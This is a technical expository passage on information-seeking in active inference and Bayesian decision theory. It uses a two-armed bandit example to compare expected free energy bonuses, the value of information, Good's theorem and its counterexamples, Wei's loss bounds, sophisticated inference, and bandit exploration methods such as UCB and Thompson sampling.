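Recovering all four formulas also restricts the preferences an agent can have. The target has to use the same probabilities of observations given states as the agent's model of the world. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its matching observation 60% of the time. If the agent wants the first observation 80% of the time, the equations require a preferred probability of 2 for one state and −1 for the other, which is impossible. In this example, the agent can only want an observation between 40% and 60% of the time. Preferences over observations are unrestricted only if each observation identifies exactly one state.

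In the two-armed problem, where the kind of arm is a hidden state, a preference can easily break this rule. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target distribution has the unknown arm paying out 73% of the time, which some mixture of 0.8 and 0.2 arms could produce. Doubling the rewards raises that share to 88%, which no mixture could produce. A programmer can still build a working agent by stating preferences over observations alone or states alone, but a justification for one formula does not automatically apply to another.

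Champion and colleagues also discuss a 2023 reply from physics by Friston, Da Costa and others, who derive the objective from the statistical mechanics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems observations reveal states almost perfectly, so the different versions of risk coincide and ambiguity vanishes. Friston and his co-authors call the ambiguity term redundant there, but keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The derivation does not cover noisy worlds, where ambiguity affects what an agent does.

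### When the epistemic term discourages exploration

Small changes to the formula can reverse its effect. *Deconstructing deep active inference*, an earlier paper by Champion and others, tests this on a task where the agent sees an image of a shape and can move it up, down, left or right. It should take squares to the bottom-left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. One neural network predicts the next hidden state, and another infers that state from the next image. The epistemic term is the divergence between the prediction and the inference. It enters expected free energy with a positive sign, so the agent benefits from keeping it small.

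Over 500,000 training steps, the agent that minimised expected free energy almost always chose "down". It became good at predicting the results of that action but stayed uncertain about the others. Moving down also earned an average reward of zero, while an agent that never crossed the bottom line received −1. An otherwise identical agent that maximised only reward solved the task. In a further test, agents first trained on reward alone for 200,000 steps, and then adding just 1% of the epistemic term sharply reduced their reward.

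This is poor evidence against seeking information, because the term penalised changes of belief instead of rewarding them. One of the three other variants tested rewarded the fall in entropy from the predicted to the inferred state, which is close to ordinary information gain. That agent also failed, but its training broke down numerically in the run with occasional random actions, so its failure is weak evidence about the objective.

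Two calculations with simple probability tables show the same problem without neural networks. They use the version of the epistemic term from the previous section, which keeps the model's own P(*s* | *y*). When the observations become less informative, the term falls, as it should. But it also falls when the observations stay equally noisy and the model's prior over states moves away from the agent's prediction, even though the updated belief then differs more from the prediction. In that case, maximising the term would favour the smallest change of belief. Anyone who derives an epistemic term therefore has to check that it still measures information gain after the approximations.

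### Putting the drive into the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, reply to the problem of derivation by changing the generative model and leaving variational free energy as it is. They multiply the model by a distribution over preferred states and by three *epistemic priors*:

- The prior on plans is proportional to exp(H[Q(*s* | π)]), which favours plans that could lead to many different states.
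- The prior on states is proportional to exp(−E[H(*y* | *s*, θ)]), which favours states with predictable observations.
- The prior on pairs of states and observations is proportional to the exponential of the divergence of the new belief about θ from the old one. It favours outcomes that teach the agent about its parameters.

Minimising ordinary variational free energy on this enlarged model means minimising the average G of the agent's plans plus a *complexity* term. This term is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the original model. In the two-armed problem, either outcome of the unknown arm moves the agent's belief by 0.193 nats. The third prior multiplies the weight of those outcomes by e^0.193, or about 1.21, so the agent plans as if informative outcomes were more probable than its model of the world implies.

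Nuijten and colleagues build the drive to learn into the model through its priors. They acknowledge that they constructed these priors to produce expected free energy, and in their proof they choose each one to cancel a leftover term. The same method could produce an agent that avoids learning if the sign in the third exponent were reversed. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the agent reaches by planning, so the optimisation has to find beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other, though it converged reliably in every environment they tested.

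The construction still has practical uses. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, aims for a planner that can stop at any time with a usable answer, which message passing allows. It also criticizes earlier methods for using one objective for present observations and another for future ones. Its method has a single objective, but it attaches epistemic priors to future steps and removes them as the agent acts and observes, so the difference between perception and planning is now in the model instead of the objective.

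Nuijten and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In a T-maze, a cue shows which arm has the reward. In the "Reactivity Maze", a cue shows which position is the goal, and the agent can also settle for a safe option with a reward of 0.33 instead of 1. Moves in this maze can fail at random, depending on a setting that the agent controls. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each planner reached the goal:

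| Planner | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic priors | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Preferences only | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| Preferences, corrected for optimism | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | not run |
| Standard expected free energy | 100 | 61 | not run |

The correction for optimism stops a planner from assuming that random events will turn out in its favour. Sophisticated inference is a form of active inference that predicts how the agent's beliefs will change. The two planners without epistemic terms never visited the cue in either maze. This comparison is too narrow to establish Nuijten and colleagues' conclusion that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking, because those two planners could make later actions depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue would show. The utility-maximising mouse in the previous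 section missed the value of its cue for a similar reason.

In DoorKey, the agent sees the key and the door as it moves around, and there is no separate cue to visit. The epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate, but agents with them took about 31 steps on average, compared with 27 for the planner corrected for optimism.

### Information as a cost

The complexity term works against the epistemic priors because it penalizes changes in belief. De Vries and colleagues relate this penalty to limited computing resources. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, apply a similar idea to the information terms in free energy models generally. They accept that such terms act as exploration bonuses under certain conditions, but point out that one can also read them as penalties for processing information. This reading comes from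 bounded rationality, the study of how an agent should decide when thinking itself uses up limited resources.

The size of a divergence does not show whether the change of belief is good or bad for the agent, so finding a divergence in an objective does not settle whether the agent should want to learn. If the 0.193 nats count as a benefit, the unknown arm's score falls to 1.019 and the agent pulls that arm. If the same 0.193 nats count as a penalty, the score rises to 1.405 and the agent pulls the safe arm.

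### What a derivation could establish

If G followed from the free energy principle alone, every system covered by the principle would trade reward against information in a particular way. This would settle choices that the designer of an added bonus has to make, such as how much weight to give information and whether to count information about states, parameters or both. Researchers could then test the theory more severely, because they could no longer adjust the bonus to fit the behaviour they observe.

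But the derivation would not show that an engineer should build such a system, or that it would earn more reward than another. An agent that minimises G chooses the unknown arm on the last pull whether G comes from a theorem or from a programmer's choice. A bonus added by hand can still improve the behaviour of an agent that plans badly, so the lack of a derivation is not an argument against it. If the aim is knowledge for its own sake, a derivation can support the bonus only if one of its premises is that the agent should want knowledge.

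## How expected reward already values information

An agent that cares only about reward still has a reason to learn, because it can choose better when it knows more.

### The price of an answer

Ronald Howard, who helped to found decision analysis, imagined a clairvoyant who could remove a decision maker's uncertainty. As Wei sets out Howard's 1966 definition, the *value of perfect information* is the reward that the decision maker would give up for the clairvoyant's answer. Raiffa and Schlaifer's version covers the more usual case in which the decision maker gets only a clue. With *a* for the action and *y* for the clue:

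value of information = E over *y* of [max over *a* of E(reward | *a*, *y*)] − max over *a* of E(reward | *a*)

In the first term the agent picks an action after seeing the clue, and in the second it has to pick one action without the clue.

Suppose the agent has one pull left but can first watch somebody else pull the unknown arm. If that pull gives a reward, the agent's probability that it is the 0.8 arm rises to 0.8. The expected reward of pulling it rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the agent pulls it. If the pull gives no reward, the arm's expected reward falls to 0.32 and the agent takes the safe arm. Before watching, the agent therefore expects 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.64, compared with 0.6 without watching, so watching is worth 0.04. Learning for certain which kind of arm it is would be worth 0.1, because the agent would then expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

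In this problem, the most reward the agent should give up for information equals the rise in expected reward that the information brings. When the payoff is money and the decision maker dislikes risk, the most they should pay for information and the rise in expected utility it brings can rank information sources differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the example of an organisation with two departments that share the same attitude to risk. One department can take or refuse an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. If the organisation is moderately cautious (a "risk tolerance" of $3,000), knowing the first gamble's result in advance raises expected utility more than knowing the second's. Yet the organisation should pay only about $460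 to know the first result and about $620 to know the second. The two measures are certain to rank information sources alike across different decisions only if utility is linear in money.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information can't make a decision worse in expectation. Others had come close to proving this before him, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

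Let *i* stand for the possible states of the world, *k* for the possible results of looking, P(*i*, *k*) for their joint probability and U(*a*, *i*) for the utility of action *a* in state *i*. The two options are worth:

choosing now: max over *a* of Σₖ Σᵢ P(*i*, *k*) U(*a*, *i*)

looking first: Σₖ max over *a* of Σᵢ P(*i*, *k*) U(*a*, *i*)

The only difference is the order of the maximum and the sum over results. An agent that looks first can still choose, after every result, the action it would have chosen without looking, so it can't do worse, and it does better if some result makes another action preferable. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can impose one tax system on the whole United States or give each state the system that raises its income most. The second scheme does at least as well in every state, and so in total.

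A graph can show the same result. Let *b* be the agent's probability that the unknown arm is the 0.8 arm. With one pull left, the best available expected reward is the larger of 0.6 and 0.2 + 0.6*b*. Plotted against *b*, this is a flat line that turns upwards at *b* = 2/3. An observation can move the agent's belief up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the current one. Because the line never bends downwards, the average expected reward after the observation is at least as high as before it. The free look has value because it moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, which are on opposite sides of the bend.

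Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even when the agent can't put what it has learned into words. The agent only has to trust the learning, meaning that if it supposes it will later give a claim a certain probability, it gives the claim that same probability on that supposition. Its present probability for the claim is therefore the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

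### More bits, less use

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, while David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, compares one experiment with another. The first experiment is at least as good as the second for every decision problem exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first, meaning that someone with the first result could imitate the second by adding random noise. Suppose the agent can't watch the unknown arm and must rely on a witness who misreports one pull in ten. The witness's report is a garbling of the look, so no decision maker should prefer it. For the agent with one pull left, the report is worth 0.022, compared with 0.04 for the look.

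A garbling also never has a higher information gain than the original. But an experiment with lower information gain isn't necessarily a garbling of the other, and in most pairs neither experiment is a garbling of the other. For those pairs, the better experiment depends on the decision, and information gain doesn't determine which one is better.

An inspector might examine the unknown arm's mechanism, never finding a fault in a 0.8 arm but finding one in a 0.2 arm half the time. The inspection gives 0.311 bits about the arm, more than the 0.278 bits from the free look, but it is worthless to an agent choosing between the unknown arm and a safe 0.6. If the inspector finds a fault, the agent still chooses the safe arm. If not, the probability of the 0.8 arm rises to two-thirds and the unknown arm's expected reward rises to exactly 0.6, so the agent gains nothing by switching. If the safe arm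 gave 0.4, the agent would pull the unknown arm by default, and the inspection would be worth 0.05, against 0.04 for the look.

Information gain does limit how useful an observation can be. Wei proves that the advantage of being able to update is at most proportional to the square root of the information gain, so an observation with no information gain has no value. This upper bound is loose. For the free look, it is √(2 × 0.193) = 0.62, about fifteen times the true value. Information gain does match usefulness for an agent whose reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

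### Planning with beliefs

So far the information has come free and before a single choice. An agent with several pulls left gets information as a by-product of acting, and usually has to give up some reward for it. The standard way to handle this is to treat the agent's belief as the state of the problem. Each action then has an expected immediate reward and leads, with known probabilities, to new beliefs. The best achievable total satisfies a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the running example, let *m* = 0.2 + 0.6*b* be the probability that the unknown arm pays, and let *b*⁺ and *b*⁻ be the agent's beliefs after a payout and after no payout. With *n* pulls left:

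Vₙ(*b*) = the larger of 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(*b*) and *m* + *m* Vₙ₋₁(*b*⁺) + (1 − *m*) Vₙ₋₁(*b*⁻)

The first expression is for the safe arm, which leaves the belief unchanged, and the second is for the unknown arm. Neither includes a term for entropy or information gain. The value of learning enters because the agent works out what it would do after each result, and it would keep pulling the unknown arm only after a good one.

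With no pulls left the value is zero, and the agent can work backwards from there:

| Pulls left | Unknown arm first, best choices afterwards | Safe arm every time | Worth of what the first pull teaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.796 | 1.8 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 2.452 | 2.4 | 0.152 |

The agent gives up 0.1 in immediate reward by trying the unknown arm. With two pulls left, the information is worth 0.04, the same as the free look, because only one decision remains after the trial. With three pulls left, the information is worth almost 0.1, and with four or more it is worth more than 0.1.

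With four pulls, the best policy is to start with the unknown arm. If the first pull pays nothing, the agent takes the safe arm for the other three. If it pays, the agent tries the unknown arm again. A failure on the second pull returns the agent's belief to an even split with two pulls left, which is too few to justify more exploration, so it switches to the safe arm. If the second pull also pays, the agent stays with the unknown arm to the end.

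An open-loop planner does the same calculation with *b* in place of *b*⁺ and *b*⁻. It estimates that the unknown arm will give 0.5 on every pull, so it never tries it, however many pulls remain. Wei proves that this planner's estimate of an action's value is never higher than the correct value, and calls the difference the value of information. With four pulls left and the unknown arm pulled first, the open-loop estimate is 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.3. The correct value is 2.452, so the value of information is 0.152, the last entry in the table.

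Statisticians and engineers have solved several problems in this way. The best known is the bandit with many independent arms, an endless series of pulls, and future rewards that are discounted at each step. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that the best policy is to score each arm separately and always pull the one with the highest score. An arm's score, called its *Gittins index*, is the sure reward per pull that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the sure reward later.

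The unknown arm has a similar break-even figure when there is a deadline. It is 0.5 with one pull left, 0.56 with two, 0.598 with three and 0.624 with four. The excess over the arm's expected reward of 0.5 grows with the number of pulls in which the agent can use what it learns. This excess comes from a calculation about reward alone, although it looks like an exploration bonus.

In control engineering, the corresponding idea is *dual control*, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced around 1960. The controller of a machine whose response is partly unknown must both steer the machine and learn how it responds. For example, an autopilot with a damaged rudder might make a small movement that doesn't improve the course but reveals how much control is left. The ideal controller makes that movement only if the expected improvement in later steering outweighs the loss from making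 it. Engineers can rarely solve the recursion exactly for real machines, and much of the field consists of approximations.

### The case against a separate term

Together, these results are a strong argument against rewarding an agent for information. The recursion gives the Bayes-optimal policy, so a bonus can only switch the agent between equally good options or make its choices worse.

In the running example, the first pull of the unknown arm yields 0.193 nats in every row of the table, but its worth to the agent ranges from 0 to 0.152. An agent that looks one pull ahead and counts each nat as one unit of reward tries the unknown arm in all four cases. It loses 0.1 on average when one pull is left and 0.06 when two are left.

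A subtler problem, identified by Wei, is that an agent given a bonus for information gain may be "distracted" from the reward. For an agent that maximizes only reward, a more certain belief is worth more on average. Information gain tends to fall as certainty rises, because the agent has less left to learn. Pulling the unknown arm offers 0.193 nats when the agent thinks both kinds of arm are equally likely, 0.126 when it is 80% sure which kind it is, and zero when it is certain.

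An agent that is rewarded for learning may even refuse free information. Suppose it has one pull left and gets two units of reward per nat, but only for what its own pulls teach it. If it pulls the unknown arm without knowing which kind it is, its expected score is 0.5 + 0.386 = 0.886, where 0.386 is the bonus for learning. If a clairvoyant tells it the arm's kind beforehand, its expected score is only 0.7, because the pull can then teach it nothing. It would therefore refuse the clairvoyant's free answer, which an agent without the bonus would accept.

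The argument is hard to fault for an agent that can carry out the recursion and whose reward includes everything that matters. Anyone who wants to give such an agent a bonus for learning has to dispute Good's theorem or the framework around it.

### When free evidence can hurt

Philosophers have disputed much of Good's theorem. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion, as usually stated, clearly false. Wheeler defends the principle and argues that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent should weigh against the benefit. Whoever is right, the exceptions do little to support a bonus for learning, because in all of them information is worth less to the agent than Good's proof implies, and a bonus would push the agent further towards evidence it has reason to avoid.

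Wheeler's diagnosis fits several cases, the simplest being one where observing directly reduces reward. If watching the unknown arm reduces reward by 0.05, the agent should decline, since the information is worth only 0.04. Observing something can also spoil it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry. Gathering information can also delay action. If free information were always available and the agent could always postpone its decision, an agent that never refused free information would never act.

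Good's proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly and then choose the best action. In one of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Suppose the agent in the running example expects the same. After seeing a payout it would take the safe arm, and after seeing none it would pull an arm with an expected reward of 0.32. The average is 0.46, so the free look is worth −0.14. An agent that distrusts its future reasoning can rationally avoid evidence, or arrange in advance not to act on it. Ulysses did the latter when he had himself tied to the mast, because he expected the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks were safe.

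Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which the agent reasons well but sees imperfectly. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance shows the position only to within one step. The agent can bet that the hand is on an odd number or on an even one. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, the agent gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. An agent that looks picks the losing bet at every position, so it is sure to lose 60 cents.

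The example assumes that an agent can have a piece of evidence without knowing precisely what evidence it has. Otherwise the agent could work backwards, because only a hand at 53 leaves exactly those three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow defend this assumption but admit that it is controversial. The example also needs the agent to spread its belief fairly evenly over the three positions, since an agent that was 80% sure of the middle one would buy the winning bet. The problem can't arise in the usual POMDP, where the agent always knows which observation it has received. Ahmed and Salow would replace "look before you leap" with advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way of doing that.

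Attitudes to risk create a different kind of exception. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent may give improvements over the worst outcome less weight than their probabilities. Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that looking for more evidence is sometimes irrational for such an agent, because the risk that the evidence misleads it outweighs the likely benefit.

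The running example shows this if the agent has one pull left and weights each improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. An arm that it knows pays 80% of the time is then worth 0.8² = 0.64 to it, more than the safe 0.6, so the agent would pull the 0.8 arm if a clairvoyant named it. Before hearing the answer, however, the agent faces a 10% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 0.6 and a 40% chance of 1 if it accepts the clairvoyant's offer. It values that prospect at 0.9² × 0.6 + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.55, less than the safe 0.6, so it would rather pull the safe arm without hearing the answer. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even from a purely epistemic point of view.

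The theorem also doesn't carry over to agents whose probabilities are imprecise, as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* Such an agent has a range of probabilities where it lacks the evidence for a single number. Suppose it can have either a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin landed heads. The bet is worth 0.5, so it takes the bet. Now somebody offers to tell it whether the coin landed the same way as a second coin, whose bias is entirely unknown. If it did, the first coin is exactly as likely to be heads as the second, and that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If it didn't, the probability is just as uncertain. An agent that judges bets by the worst probability in its range would then value the bet at zero and take the sure 0.4, whichever answer it heard. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer. Bradley and Steele note that their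 result depends partly on how such an agent should handle a series of decisions, which is disputed.

Wheeler's reply is less convincing in these last two cases, because nobody charges the agent for the evidence and the evidence does not interfere with the world. Counting the agent's dislike of the evidence as a cost would make the principle that free information never hurts true by definition. A defender of Good's theorem would do better to answer that agents shouldn't have these preferences, and their willingness to pay for ignorance is some reason to think so.

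The theorem depends on the theory of choice in another way. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable test predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. *Evidential* decision theory ranks actions by how good a sign they are, so it favours taking only the opaque box. Skyrms adds a free chance to look inside the opaque box first. A person who followed evidential theory would take both boxes after looking, whatever was inside. Because taking both is a sign that the million isn't there, they would refuse to look. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds under *causal* decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects.

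Looking can also leave an agent worse off because of how other people react, without any puzzle about prediction. Suppose the owner of the safe arm offers 0.6 to customers who know nothing about the unknown arm, but cuts the offer to 0.5 for anyone seen watching it. An agent that watches now expects 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is less than 0.6. A secret look would still be worth 0.04, so the harm comes from the owner knowing that the agent has looked. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to a related effect in 1971. Two people who face the same risk of an illness can both gain by agreeing to share the cost if either falls ill. If a public test first reveals who will get it, the healthy one has no reason to sign, so the test prevents an agreement that would have benefited both beforehand.

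## Information gain as a substitute for planning ahead

An agent that can solve the recursion over beliefs does not need an information bonus. Most agents cannot solve it, and a bonus may recover some of the reward they lose by planning badly.

### Why planners fall short

In the two-armed problem, the agent's belief is a single number, the probability that the unknown arm is the 0.8 arm. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) considers an agent that has to learn where each action leads from each state. Its belief needs a count for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 counts with only ten states and four actions. A Bayes-optimal planner has to treat every possible set of counts as a separate situation. One exception is the bandit with independent arms, which the Gittins index solves.

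The number of possible futures also multiplies with each move a planner looks ahead. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze with 64 squares and five possible moves, where there are about 10¹⁰ paths to consider when looking four moves ahead and 10¹⁵ when looking six moves ahead.

An open-loop planner avoids much of this growth by ignoring the branches that different observations would create. It still updates its belief after each real observation. A *closed-loop* planner works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation.

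Adding the value of information to each action would correct an open-loop planner exactly. With four pulls left, this would add 0.152 to the unknown arm's value. But the agent would need the full recursion to calculate that figure. Information gain takes much less computation because it depends only on the next observation.

The table shows how well an information bonus substitutes for planning ahead in the two-armed problem. The planner with the bonus counts each nat of information gain as one unit of reward. Before every pull, it compares the safe arm's 0.6 with the unknown arm's expected reward plus its information gain.

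| Total pulls | Open-loop planner | Open-loop planner with bonus | Bayes-optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.140 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.780 | 1.800 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.442 | 2.452 |
| 10 | 6.000 | 6.463 | 6.463 |

With four pulls, the bonus recovers about four-fifths of what the open-loop planner loses, and with ten it recovers almost all of it. With three or fewer, it makes the planner worse.

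The agent with the bonus also falls short over very long runs. If the first pull pays nothing, the unknown arm's score drops to 0.32 + 0.126 = 0.446, so the agent takes the safe arm. It learns nothing from the safe arm, so it never tries the unknown arm again. A Bayes-optimal agent would try the unknown arm again if it had 17 or more pulls left. When the unknown arm is the 0.8 arm, the agent with the bonus has a 25% chance of permanently abandoning it. Its average reward therefore approaches 0.675 per pull, compared with 0.7 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 0.6 for the open-loop planner.

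### A bound on the loss

To examine whether an information bonus helps an open-loop planner in general, Wei rewrites expected free energy as a reward for each belief and action. The standard active inference agent then differs from the open-loop planner only in its reward, which includes information gain. It differs from the Bayes-optimal agent in this reward and also because it assumes that observations will not change its belief.

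Wei splits the reward an agent loses, relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, into parts due to its choice of actions, its altered reward and its wrong assumption about beliefs. Wei's idea is to set the information bonus against the cost of the wrong assumption, which is at most proportional to the square root of the information gain. For an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ at each step, the resulting bounds are:

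loss without the bonus ≤ *D*/(1 − γ) + (*C* + 1)γ*Rε*/(1 − γ)²

loss with the bonus ≤ the same amount − (*C* + 1)*ε*/(1 − γ)

Here *ε* is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and *R* is the largest possible absolute reward. *C* limits how much more often the agent reaches any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does. *D* measures how far the Bayes-optimal policy's actions fall short of the best actions, according to the open-loop planner's estimates.

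The bonus lowers the upper bound on the loss, but in the first three rows of the table it raises the loss itself. The bounds are also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, one policy's total discounted reward can't trail another's by more than 10. Under Wei's assumptions, the information part of the bound is at least 360 without the bonus and 320 with it, so neither bound rules out any possible loss.

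The theorem also assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information gain. The loss from the wrong assumption depends on the square root of the gain, while the bonus depends on the gain itself. To subtract one from the other, the proof replaces √(2 × gain) with the gain, which is a valid upper bound only when the gain is at least 2. The unknown arm provides 0.193 nats. No observation with fewer than eight possible outcomes can provide 2 nats, and an agent learning fixed parameters can't keep gaining that much, because it eventually has little left to learn. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of learning that parameter information gain is meant for. Wei calls the assumption conservative and notes that in many practical problems the value of information soon falls to zero, after which the three policies behave almost alike.

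Wei also assumes that the bonus does not increase the part of the loss due to the choice of actions, reasoning that an agent with the bonus should behave more like the Bayes-optimal one. The assumption is plausible when exploration is worthwhile, but it is much of what a defender of the bonus would want to prove.

The agent's preferences must also be strong enough relative to its bonuses for information gain. After an observation, the agent has less left to learn, so its future bonuses shrink. Wei requires the expected reward of the Bayes-optimal policy's actions to rise, on average, by at least as much as the bonuses fall. The first of four pulls meets this condition. Half the time it gives a reward, and the agent then pulls an arm whose expected reward has risen by 0.18 and whose information gain has fallen by 0.066. Otherwise the agent takes the safe arm, for which nothing has changed.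 On average, expected reward rises by 0.09 and information gain falls by 0.033. If all the rewards were a third as large, the condition would fail.

The theorem identifies what the bonus could make up for, but evidence that the bonus works in practice has to come from examples such as the table.

### How the bonus distracts

The condition on preferences exists because the bonus changes the shape of the reward. Without a bonus, the expected reward from one pull of the unknown arm, plotted against the agent's belief, is a straight line. Information gain adds a dome-shaped curve to this line. Wei proves that the combined reward is *concave*, meaning that its value at an average of several beliefs is at least as high as the average of its values at those beliefs.

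For example, the unknown arm scores 0.693 when the agent considers both kinds of arm equally likely. After a free look, the average score for pulling it falls to 0.626, because the expected reward is unchanged on average and the agent has less to learn from the pull. The look still lets the agent switch arms, but the added certainty lowers the pull's score, sometimes by enough that the agent refuses free information, as in the clairvoyant example.

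Wei points to active sensing as an alternative. It rewards an agent for how certain it expects to be after its next observation, rather than for the expected increase in certainty. This reward is convex in the belief, so an agent doesn't lose reward by having learned something earlier. Active sensing can still lead an agent to seek facts that don't matter for its task.

### Paying twice for the same information

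An information-gain bonus is easiest to defend in a planner that otherwise ignores the value of learning, but Friston and colleagues add one to a planner that already accounts for it. Their *sophisticated inference* is a closed-loop form of active inference. For each action, the agent considers the possible outcomes, updates its belief for each one, works out what it would do next, and adds the average expected free energy of those later actions. To limit the search, it drops any branch whose probability falls below 1/16. In their maze, this leaves several hundred paths instead of billions.

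The expected free energy at each step still includes information gain. The agent is therefore paid once for learning something and again for the better choices that follow. These are the rewards over four pulls, with an information weight of 1:

| | No bonus | Information bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-loop planner | 2.400 | 2.442 |
| Closed-loop planner | 2.452 | 2.442 |

The information bonus helps the open-loop planner but hurts the closed-loop one. Both agents with the bonus go back to the unknown arm after one payout and one failure, when only two pulls remain and the extra information is no longer worth the reward given up to get it. Wei therefore says that sophisticated inference can no longer be considered an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. It already models correctly how beliefs change, and the information bonus moves it away from the policy it would otherwise have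 reached.

In a simulation by Friston and colleagues, rats in a T-maze made two moves in each of 32 trials. A cue indicated which arm held the reward with 95% accuracy. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left. A rat that planned two moves ahead kept checking the cue until trial 16, while one that planned a single move ahead stopped at trial 10. When the cue was mildly unpleasant, the two-move rat still used it, then began going straight for the reward at trial 12. The one-move rat never left the centre of the maze.

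The second result shows the value of planning further ahead, since the rat that planned only one move ahead had the same information bonus and still failed. The longer checking in the first result fits the double-counting argument but doesn't prove it. The only rat without an information bonus also planned just one move ahead, so the simulation can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of planning further ahead.

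Friston and colleagues also describe a similar game as "engineered to confound agents" that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. The payoffs are equal only when the moves are fixed in advance. The utility-maximising mouse missed the value of its cue because it, too, considered only fixed sequences.

In another simulation, a rat had to learn which squares of the maze gave shocks. Within four visits of eight moves each, it learned enough to take the shortest path to its goal, and it explored mainly the part of the maze around that path. But much of its exploration came from the large-count approximation, as it did for the rat that Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated. With a starting count of 1/64 for each of the two outcomes, the approximation gives a bonus of 16 nats for an unvisited square, while the rat's preference for safety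 over a shock was only 2 nats.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, find another way in which these agents count information twice. Suppose an agent can see its state but doesn't know where its actions lead. Its state term then equals its total uncertainty about the next state, part of which is uncertainty about its own model. The agent resolves that part when it makes the move, and is rewarded for it twice, once through the state term and again through the parameter term.

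Defenders of active inference reply that the agent isn't trying to maximise reward. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, distinguish always seeking the most rewarding outcome from seeking each outcome in proportion to its preferred probability. They accept that the resulting balance between exploring and exploiting "may not be reward-maximizing". Friston and colleagues likewise treat seeking more information than a task requires as part of the theory.

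This answers the charge of double counting, because an agent can't be rewarded too much for information if information is part of what it wants. But it also rules out defending the bonus as a substitute for planning, since the agent would keep the bonus however well it planned. The answer also has odd consequences when preferences are built from rewards. In the two-armed problem, these preferences assign a preferred probability of 18% to receiving no reward. A designer who chose rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 probably didn't want the agent to get nothing on 18% of its pulls.

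### Other substitutes and their guarantees

Several other methods encourage exploration without full planning. Researchers often judge them by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true model from the start. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps *T*, the average loss per step stays constant, but if it grows only as √*T*, the average loss shrinks to zero.

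**Upper confidence bounds.** An agent using this method scores each action by the highest value still plausible given the data, then picks the action with the highest score. In UCB1, a common version for bandits, the score is the arm's average reward so far plus √(2 ln *t*/*n*), where *t* is the total number of pulls so far and *n* is the number of pulls of that arm. An arm chosen for its optimistic score either turns out to be good or gives the agent data that lower the score. Over *T* pulls, regret grows only slightly faster than √*T*, even in the worst case. The agent is slow to give up on an arm. If the safe arm's reward is known, an agent using UCB1 keeps pulling the unknown arm until that arm has failed 16 times in a row.

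In **Thompson sampling**, the agent draws one model at random from its belief and acts as if that model were true. It pulls the unknown arm half the time at first and a fifth of the time after one failure, so it still occasionally returns to an arm that has done badly. Averaged over the agent's prior, its regret in a bandit also grows at most as √*T*.

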